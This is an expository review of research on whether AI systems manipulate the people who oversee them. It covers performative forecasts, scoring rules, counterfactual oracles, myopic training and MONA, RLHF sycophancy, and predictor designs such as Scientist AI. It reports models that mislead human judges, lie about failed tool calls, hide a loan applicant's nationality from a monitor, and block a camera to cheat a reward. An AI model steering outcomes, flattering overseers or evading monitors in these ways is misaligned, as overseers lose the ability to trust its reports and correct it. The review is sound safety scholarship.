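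In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two survey experiments in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months later.

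None of this is very reassuring for our overseer, whose job includes reading the safety report, whereas a voter can ignore a chatbot. The effect also needs to last only until the overseer approves the release.

### Rhetoric is knowledge of people too

These persuaders succeeded without studying each person closely, but they still had some knowledge of people in general. Language models can learn what people tend to find convincing from the arguments people write and the replies to them.

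Hackenburg and colleagues supplied some of this knowledge themselves. They told the models to persuade by providing information because earlier experiments had found this to be the most effective strategy for changing opinions. The models' method therefore depended partly on how earlier participants had reacted. The results show that a system can influence people without modelling them individually, but not that it can do so without any modelling of people.

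A system that knows nothing about people could still learn to influence them by trial and error. Suppose it sends one message to 10,000 people and another to 10,000 others, and the messages have true success rates of 5% and 6%. If it then picks the message with more successes, it will pick the better one about 99.9% of the time. The system would then have a very crude model of people, a record of which message works better. It would have far fewer chances to learn how to influence a single overseer.

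Keeping personal data from a system could therefore make targeted manipulation harder without preventing influence that works on most people. Limits on what the system writes may help more. Slowing the AI down reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the coached debaters. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. But accuracy alone isn't enough, since persuaders in the 2025 version of Moore's game weren't allowed to state anything false and could still win by leaving out B's advantages.

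## Would a system rewarded for accurate forecasts steer the people it forecasts?

In most of the experiments so far, someone decided in advance which response they wanted from people. A system that only makes forecasts and is rewarded for accuracy has no such target. It might still have an incentive to influence people, because one way to be accurate is to make the forecast come true.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a forecasting system rewarded for accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, an essay about the story, describes several ways the pursuit of accuracy could go wrong. If the system predicts that stocks will rise, investors buy and stocks rise. The system also gains from anything that makes people easier to forecast. The story's protagonist recalls George Orwell's image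 of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

A *performative prediction* is a forecast that changes the outcome once people hear it. The change may make the forecast true, as with the stocks, or false.

### Forecasts that changed events

One real example in the same essay is a projection from the summer of 2014 that Ebola cases would reach 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The actual number was far lower, perhaps partly because the projection served as a "call to arms" that helped bring about an international response.

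Days before the 2016 US election, FBI director James Comey sent Congress a letter about a reopened investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that he sent it partly because he assumed Clinton would win. The essay also suggests that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory lowered turnout, which is plausible but harder to establish.

States have sometimes made people easier to predict. For example, permanent surnames helped officials work out how many people they could tax or conscript, and local populations often resisted adopting them.

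None of these cases involves a forecaster that shaped events to improve its own record. The closest is a poll of doubtful origin that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On a betting site, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll were partly trying to move the market, but they denied it.

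The essay also quotes a mathematical analysis of election polls, which found that several different forecasts might each come true if a pollster published it. Publishing some of these forecasts could make a candidate win who would otherwise have lost, so a pollster with a perfect record could still have decided the election.

### Why accuracy can reward influence

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which honest reporting scores best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing a probability p when the real probability is q. The rule is proper if

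S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the maximum. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect −0.61, while one who says 90% can expect −0.76. Developers use the same rule, with the sign reversed, to train language models to predict text.

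An honest forecaster scores better on some questions than on others. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, its expected score is −0.69 for an event with an even chance and −0.06 for one with a 99% chance. For a forecaster that can't affect events, this difference depends only on which questions it is asked, but one that can affect them has an incentive to make outcomes more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this influence with a response function f. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the real probability becomes f(p). A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate once people have heard it, meaning f(p) = p.

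In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected logarithmic scores for these three forecasts and for two others.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected score |
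|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.30 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

A forecaster that had to give an accurate answer would never choose 60%, because that leaves the outcome too uncertain. It would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though the bank is fairly safe at 10% and will almost certainly collapse at 90%.

But the forecaster can score better by being inaccurate. If it announces 97% instead of 90%, it frightens more depositors and raises the real chance of a run to 94%. The forecast is now 3 points too high, but its score improves because the outcome is more predictable. No other forecast scores higher, so a forecaster that simply maximised its score would help bring down the bank. Exaggerating in the other direction gains less, but only because of the exact shape of this response function.

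### How inaccurate is the best-scoring forecast?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the bank example is typical. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is the best-scoring forecast. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough.

They also limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p, and let L be the number of points by which the real probability moves for each point added to the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

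|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

G′ measures how quickly an accurate forecaster's score changes as the probability changes, and so how much the forecaster can gain by influencing it. G″ measures how large the penalty is for a small misstatement. The possible error therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and the gain from using it, and shrinks as the penalty grows.

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gives probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The best-scoring forecast can then differ from the real chance by at most L × |p − ½|, where L is the most the real chance can move per point of change in the forecast. Suppose a company shows an overseer a forecast of whether the overseer will approve a safety report, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance of approval by 2, so L is 0.2. If a forecast of 70% would be accurate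 once shown, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which raises the real chance to about 71%. The error is a little over 5 points, which equals the limit, while the overseer's chance of approving rises by only about 1 point. Weak influence can therefore distort the forecast more than it changes the decision.

The errors are similar in size when a question has more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random response functions for questions with five possible answers. The median distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.076, slightly more than the 0.071 produced by moving 5 percentage points of probability from one answer to another.

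### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule for which G′(p) = e^(Kp), with K large enough. G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. In the overseer example, K = 20 would keep the forecast within 1 point of the truth.

As a side effect, the rule penalizes equal misstatements very unequally. With K = 20, a small misstatement near 67% is penalized 28 times as much as an equal one near 50%. If the forecaster had more influence, with L = 1, the same guarantee would require K = 100, and the ratio would be about 17 million. A system trained under such a rule might learn very little about questions where misstatements are penalized lightly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has this problem, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted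 error shrinks.

The forecaster would still have a reason to choose between fixed points. G rises with p under this rule, so the highest fixed point always scores best. In the bank example, that point is a 90% chance of collapse. A designer could reverse the rule so that the lowest one scores best, but would then need to know which outcome is better, and would be using the forecaster to steer people towards it.

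The method fails for three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, all possible forecasts lie along a line, and the designer can make the score curve sharply enough along it. With three or more, forecasts can vary in more than one direction, and no score can curve sharply enough in every direction at every forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some error must remain, and that when influence is small, the smallest error anyone can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does.

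*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, which are more likely to catch larger misstatements. One of its models works like the overseer example, where the best-scoring forecast was 77% instead of 70%. If the expected penalty equals the square of the misstatement, the best-scoring forecast falls to 72.5%. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 70.4%. But no strictly proper rule makes it exactly 70%, however large the penalty, because a very small exaggeration raises the expected score through influence by more than the expected penalty lowers it.

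Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee, minus any audit penalty, instead of rewarding accuracy. The forecaster then does best by being honest. This could suit a salaried human expert. But the auditor has to know something about the real probability to recognise a misstatement, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm.

### Forecasts for each possible response

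Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each response people might make. The Ebola projection did this for one response, since it assumed that nobody would do more to stop the epidemic. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows why this can help, using a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50% is then wrong because no wave comes, and a lower forecast is wrong because a wave does. But a forecaster can correctly give a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it.

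Such *conditional forecasts* have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Scoring them is harder, because people observe the outcome of only one response. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a company has two launch plans, with real success rates of 50% and 25%, and follows whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company follows the first plan, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the company follows the second, and the expected score improves to −0.19. The company doesn't discover the lie because it never tries the first plan.

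Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One of their solutions is to separate the forecaster's error from the outcome's own unpredictability. If the real probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected quadratic loss is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The second term makes the more predictable plan attractive to the forecaster. If the penalty consists of only the first term, an honest forecast of either plan incurs no penalty, so the forecaster has no reason to steer the company towards one of them. But it also isn't penalized for lying about the untried plan, unless the company sometimes tries plans at random.

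To estimate the first term, someone has to observe at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same response. An online shop that shows a forecast to thousands of customers could do this easily. It would be much harder to do for a bank run, which happens once and changes the bank.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes scoring each of two or more forecasters by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering people towards a predictable outcome, because doing so improves the others' accuracy just as much.

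In the launch example, suppose two forecasters both claim that the first plan has a 20% chance. The company follows the second plan, both forecast it correctly, and both score zero. But either could outscore the other by giving the true figure of 50%. Under the decision rule that Hudson analyses first, the company believes the most favourable forecast for each plan, so it would now follow the first plan. The honest forecaster's average quadratic score would be −0.25 and the other's −0.34, and this lead of 0.09 makes the shared lie unstable.

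Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing its answer, the company follows the plan it would really prefer and all the forecasts for that plan are honest. Among rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the real probabilities and that people describe their options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal might lead them to choose a cheap dish, so the forecast can still influence the outcome it describes.

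### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing the reward for influence by scoring only forecasts that nobody sees. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. The paper's design, a *counterfactual oracle*, has a small probability that nobody reads its answer. When that happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

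The oracle's reward is thus

R = S(answer, outcome) if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. For a bank run, it would give the chance of one happening without its announcement, and would gain nothing by frightening depositors.

Rewarding a system only for forecasts that nobody reads removes its incentive to influence people, but the forecasts people do read can still affect them, and can be wrong as a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but publishing this raised the actual profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have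 had to be 10.5 to be accurate. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read.

It also limits what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer and resist manipulation itself. To find out whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they don't see the forecast. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after losing the first one's answer, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

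*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the unread case occurs only in the model that the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but the design's safety would depend on the system planning with that model. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests a simpler approach, asking the system to forecast what would happen if people ignored its forecast. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this approach doesn't change what the system is rewarded for.

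### Does training create the incentive?

The calculations about banks and overseers assume a forecaster that accounts for its own influence and picks the answer with the highest expected score. They show that rewarding accuracy on real outcomes can favour steering. Whether a trained system would act on that incentive also depends on how developers train it.

Developers can train a forecasting system on an archive of questions whose answers are already known. The system's outputs during training can't change those answers, so it can't improve its score by bringing an outcome about. This is a form of consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the system's deployed outputs. A system trained this way can become an excellent forecaster without being rewarded for steering people.

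Even training on live outcomes doesn't always reward steering. In gradient descent, the usual method, each update adjusts the system towards a forecast that would have scored better on the outcome that occurred, without accounting for how a different forecast might have changed that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to fixed points, which are forecasts that match the probabilities they bring about, rather than to the exaggerated forecasts that score best.

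The system can still end up at a harmful fixed point. In the bank example, suppose each new forecast equals the real chance of a run given the previous forecast. A system that starts at 50% moves to 48%, then 45%, and eventually settles at 10%. One that starts at 65% moves to 66%, then 67%, and eventually settles at 90%. Neither system benefits from a collapse, and the starting forecast alone determines where each one settles. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* notes that something similar could happen without further training if people kept asking the same question and the system took its previous answer into account each time.

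Other methods do reward steering. In some kinds of reinforcement learning on live outcomes, the system learns from scores that include the effects of its influence. Influence also affects the records if developers run many versions of a system and keep the ones with the best records, even if each version learned only by ordinary gradient descent. Someone could also add a planner to search for the best-scoring forecast.

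Hudson describes another possible route to steering, in which a system learns only from historical data but then works in a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome. The historical data can't determine what it will do there, because a system that reports what it expects and one that chooses whichever forecast will score best would give the same answers in training. The two differ only when forecasts have effects.

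Hudson's experiments deliberately built in an incentive to steer, so they don't test whether one would arise otherwise. Small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker, and training took account of how each forecast would change the decision. The networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker did worse than with competing forecasters. Hudson then tried to remove the steering. Training that ignored a forecast's effect on the decision, as training on historical data would, reduced it. Making two different forecasts from the same network compete reduced it faster and further.

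## Does rewarding only immediate results prevent manipulation?

Hudson reduced steering by training networks as if their forecasts had no effect on the decision. A broader remedy is to reward a system only for the result of its present step, ignoring everything that happens afterward. Manipulation often requires giving something up now for a later gain, as when the trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' game repaid people generously at first and then exploited their trust. A system rewarded only for its present score has no incentive to do this.

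Suppose the company's drafting system submits a safety report every week, and the overseer gives each one a score. The system can add a paragraph praising the overseer's judgment. The overseer finds the paragraph a waste of time and takes off 1 point, but warms to the system and gives the next report 3 points more than it would otherwise have received. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, reinforcement learning favours whatever raises

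r₁ + γr₂.

The discount factor γ sets how much the later score counts. Flattering the overseer changes the total by −1 + 3γ, so it raises the total if γ is above 1/3. A system that counts both scores in full (γ = 1) gains 2 points from flattery, while one that counts only the first (γ = 0) loses 1.

*Myopia* means choosing outputs only for their immediate score. In reinforcement learning, it corresponds to a discount factor of zero (γ = 0). Myopia prevents flattery here because the praise lowers the score of the report that contains it. If the overseer enjoys the praise, myopia no longer prevents flattery.

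| Effect on this score | Effect on the next | System that counts both | Myopic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | Flatters (+2) | Doesn't flatter (−1) |
| +1 | +3 | Flatters (+4) | Flatters (+1) |
| +1 | −3 | Doesn't flatter (−2) | Flatters (+1) |

In the second row, the praise sways the overseer immediately, so myopia does not prevent the manipulation. In the last row, the overseer enjoys the praise but later sees through it and gives the next report a lower score. In that case, the system that looks ahead behaves better than the myopic one.

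The answer also depends on what counts as a step. Praise in a report's introduction can earn the overseer's goodwill for the conclusions. A myopic system gains nothing from this if the overseer scores each section separately, because the benefit comes in a later step, but it can gain if the overseer gives the whole report a single score.

Setting γ to zero makes the training objective myopic, but the trained system may still pursue longer-term ends. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, that language models trained to predict one word or part of a word at a time still write coherent paragraphs. A model could similarly learn from human writing that people flatter someone today to get a favour tomorrow. Myopic training wouldn't reward this habit but might not remove it.

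### Making people easier to please

Systems that recommend videos or articles can earn more reward in the long term by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it changes his tastes, and each later one earns 100 points. Showing them at every one of T steps earns a total of 100(T − 2) points, which is positive if the system maximizes its total over three or more steps.

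A system rewarded only for immediate results would never start showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it would keep showing them if he already liked them. Carroll and colleagues call the length of the horizon over which a system is rewarded a useful but imperfect way to limit influence, and warn that shortening it can create other incentives to influence people. They also show that scoring every step by Bob's original tastes would still leave the system a reason to influence him. If he started out liking conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him, which would lock in a taste he might otherwise have outgrown.

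An earlier simulation gives a rough idea of how much myopia helps. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers penalized a third recommender for moving preferences away from safer paths, such as the one they would have followed under random recommendations.

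On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender predictably did best, since its training discouraged the shifts being measured. The myopic recommender had no incentive to change anyone's tastes, but showing people more of what they already like can change those tastes as a side effect, and a system that ignores later effects does nothing to avoid this.

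### When approval comes at once

Most chatbot training is already fairly myopic. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says that current methods rely heavily on judgments of individual replies, with little attention to whole conversations or long-term effects on users. If rewarding immediate results prevented flattery, these chatbots should rarely flatter.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why they often do. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

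old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the reply's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a particular mistake 20% of the time, and replies that agree score 1 point more than replies that correct it. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 40% if β = 1 and to 65% if β = 2. If corrections score 1 point more instead, β = 1 lowers it to 8%. The formula contains no later score, so making the system myopic changes nothing.

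To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to many factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Searching for high-scoring replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. A short horizon therefore doesn't always produce flattery, but it still allows it where people's judgments reward it.

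One remedy is to subtract points from replies that agree with a mistake. In the example, subtracting 1 point returns the rate to 20%. But someone has to detect such replies reliably, and training against an unreliable detector could teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how such training affects human judges. The researchers trained small models that are now old to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Each training score depended on a single answer, so the models had nothing to gain from influencing later judgments. People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

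| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more likely to be correct. The question-answering model got better at inventing or selecting evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. The programming model's code became harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the judges wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong, so the problem was what the score measured.

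The judges had only three minutes to read a passage of several thousand words, and an overseer with a day to read a safety report might do better. But the judges who checked programs made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on its code and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found more extreme behaviour in chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users. In two of the four settings, each conversation consisted of a single reply. In one of these, users wanted support for harmful habits and gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage the habits within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those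 users from details of their background and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

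Extending the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are harmless.

Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less so. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

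Experience with a commercial chatbot suggests that rewarding immediate approval can encourage sycophancy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that its team trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up, but found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so training on these predictions could reproduce sycophancy. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies, so predicted approval still influences which replies are chosen, but other scores do too.

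Praise that pleases now and does harm later, as in the last row of the flattery table, also occurs in practice. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote users' well-being, says that scoring the next reply rewards agreement and validation even when they harm people in the long run. It cites a widely reported case in which a chatbot kept encouraging a user for days while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated.

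### Letting the overseer look ahead

Myopia also removes the incentive for honest actions whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question, which delays the answer but can make it much better. CharacterFlywheel's users often gave no thumbs-up to early clarifying replies, only to the final answer, so the models that predicted their feedback scored long answers above questions. A purely myopic system trained on such feedback would rarely ask clarifying questions.

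Farquhar and colleagues propose to get the necessary foresight from the overseer. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), scores each action by

immediate result + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The system maximises this sum one step at a time, and the estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the original flattery example, the overseer would probably see no future use for a paragraph of praise. The system would lose 1 point by including it and get no credit for the 3 points it adds next week. But a clarifying question could earn approval immediately.

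Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. During training, the tests were scored on correctness but not thoroughness, and the program was scored on whether it passed them. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that bad programs could pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

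In the second task, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. For the same income and expenses, it praised a Welsh applicant's finances but stressed how little an English applicant had left over. A monitor looking for references to nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

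The third task was a small grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If the program blocked the camera, it could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original experiment's published data. After ordinary training, the program blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

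None of these tasks had a human judge, so they are only indirect evidence about manipulating people. But they show that a system can learn to undermine a later evaluation when training passes the later reward back to earlier steps, and that stopping this can prevent the behavior.

MONA leaves an incentive to sway the overseer's present judgment. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. However, it still gains by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, and they acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply. They argue that misbehaviour within one step is often easier to detect than a plan spread over many, and that developers can keep steps small enough to evaluate. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge each step.

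### Where can the foresight come from?

The overseer's foresight limits what the system can learn. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for later systems whose plans people may not be able to evaluate. They argue that MONA could still produce abilities well beyond a human's, because recognising a good plan is easier than devising one.

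The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid task, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. With larger errors, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the program usually did the task without blocking the camera.

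Improving the estimates by trying out each action and seeing what follows can restore the incentive to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model, which they had stopped training, and based approval on that model's decision. The summariser again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the other model to the rewarded decision. If a human overseer replaced that model, the summariser would have an incentive to nudge the overseer in the same way.

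An overseer could instead use a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the signal hidden in the summary, correctly forecast that it would lead to a high score, and bid up the price without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the signal. A more accurate forecast can therefore make the approval less safe, because it counts any increase in the score that comes from manipulation.

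Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the grid task with learned approval. Two simple models predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the score. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because a program that usually fails has little chance to cheat.

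### How can long-term incentives return?

As with forecasters, choosing the version with the best record can reward influence even if training doesn't. In the original flattery example, a version that praises the overseer in each of ten reports loses 1 point on the first and gains 2 on each of the other nine, so it finishes 17 points ahead of an honest version. A company that compared the two versions' records would choose the flattering one.

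Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this in a simple game. Auto-induced distributional shift is when a system changes the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. In the game, one action lowered an agent's immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. With γ = 0, ordinary training almost never taught agents to choose that action.

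The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents often learned to make the investment, especially in large populations, even though the rewards and γ had not changed.

Selection isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning with γ = 0, and in three of five runs the agents made the investment 80–90% of the time. The cause was a confounder, as with the charity's mailings. Suppose 90% of flattering reports follow another flattering report, but only 10% of plain ones do. Flattering reports then score 1.7 points above the baseline on average (−1 + 0.9 × 3), and plain ones only 0.3 (0.1 × 3). A system retrained on these records could learn that flattery raises the present score by 1.4 points, when its true effect is to lower that score by 1.

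A possible solution is to rotate agents among copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefits another. In the company's case, different systems would take turns writing for each overseer. Rotation largely removed the problem in the simple game but did not work well in a simulated news service, where selecting the most accurate recommenders made readers' interests change faster and further. The additional change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so in this simulation the better predictors were the ones that benefited from changing their readers.

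Repeated use of a predictor can also produce long-term influence, much as the forecasts of a bank run drifted towards a fixed point. In a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Abram Demski describes someone who keeps asking a predictor what they will do and tends to do whatever it forecasts. Each forecast makes their behaviour a little more regular, and the next forecast reinforces the pattern.

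## Can a predictor stay a mere predictor once people use it?

In Demski's example, the influence comes from the person's habit of following the forecasts, not from any incentive in the predictor. So even if designers remove every incentive for a predictor to influence people, they still have to consider what people will do with it.

An older version of this problem is the dispute over "tool AI". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a very capable AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that we can trust a route finder because we know exactly what makes a route good, but that nobody could reliably check a far-reaching plan found by a much more capable system. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would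 tend to replace tools anyway, because agents are more useful.

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that is designed to keep prediction separate from agency. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but don't favor any outcome. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals of its own.

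*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full argument. The predictor it describes takes a statement in ordinary language, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true.

### How would Scientist AI work?

Developers would first label the training data. For a web page claiming that the Earth is flat, they would record only that a certain source made this claim at a certain time. They would enter only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts. To explain why someone claimed X, the predictor must also estimate whether X is true.

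Training then pushes the predictor towards a *Bayesian posterior*, which is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a prior and updating it on all the records. The prior here favours simple explanations. Suppose a company writes that its product passed every test. Before reading this, the predictor puts the chance that it did at 50%. It also estimates that the company would write this 95% of the time if the product had passed and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The probability that the product passed is then

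0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%.

An ordinary language model learns what companies tend to write. This predictor should learn how far to believe them.

To do that, it needs to understand people. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist who tries to work out why someone said something instead of just believing it. A good Scientist AI would therefore contain a good model of people. The design is meant to remove the incentive to manipulate, but it leaves in place much of the knowledge needed to do so.

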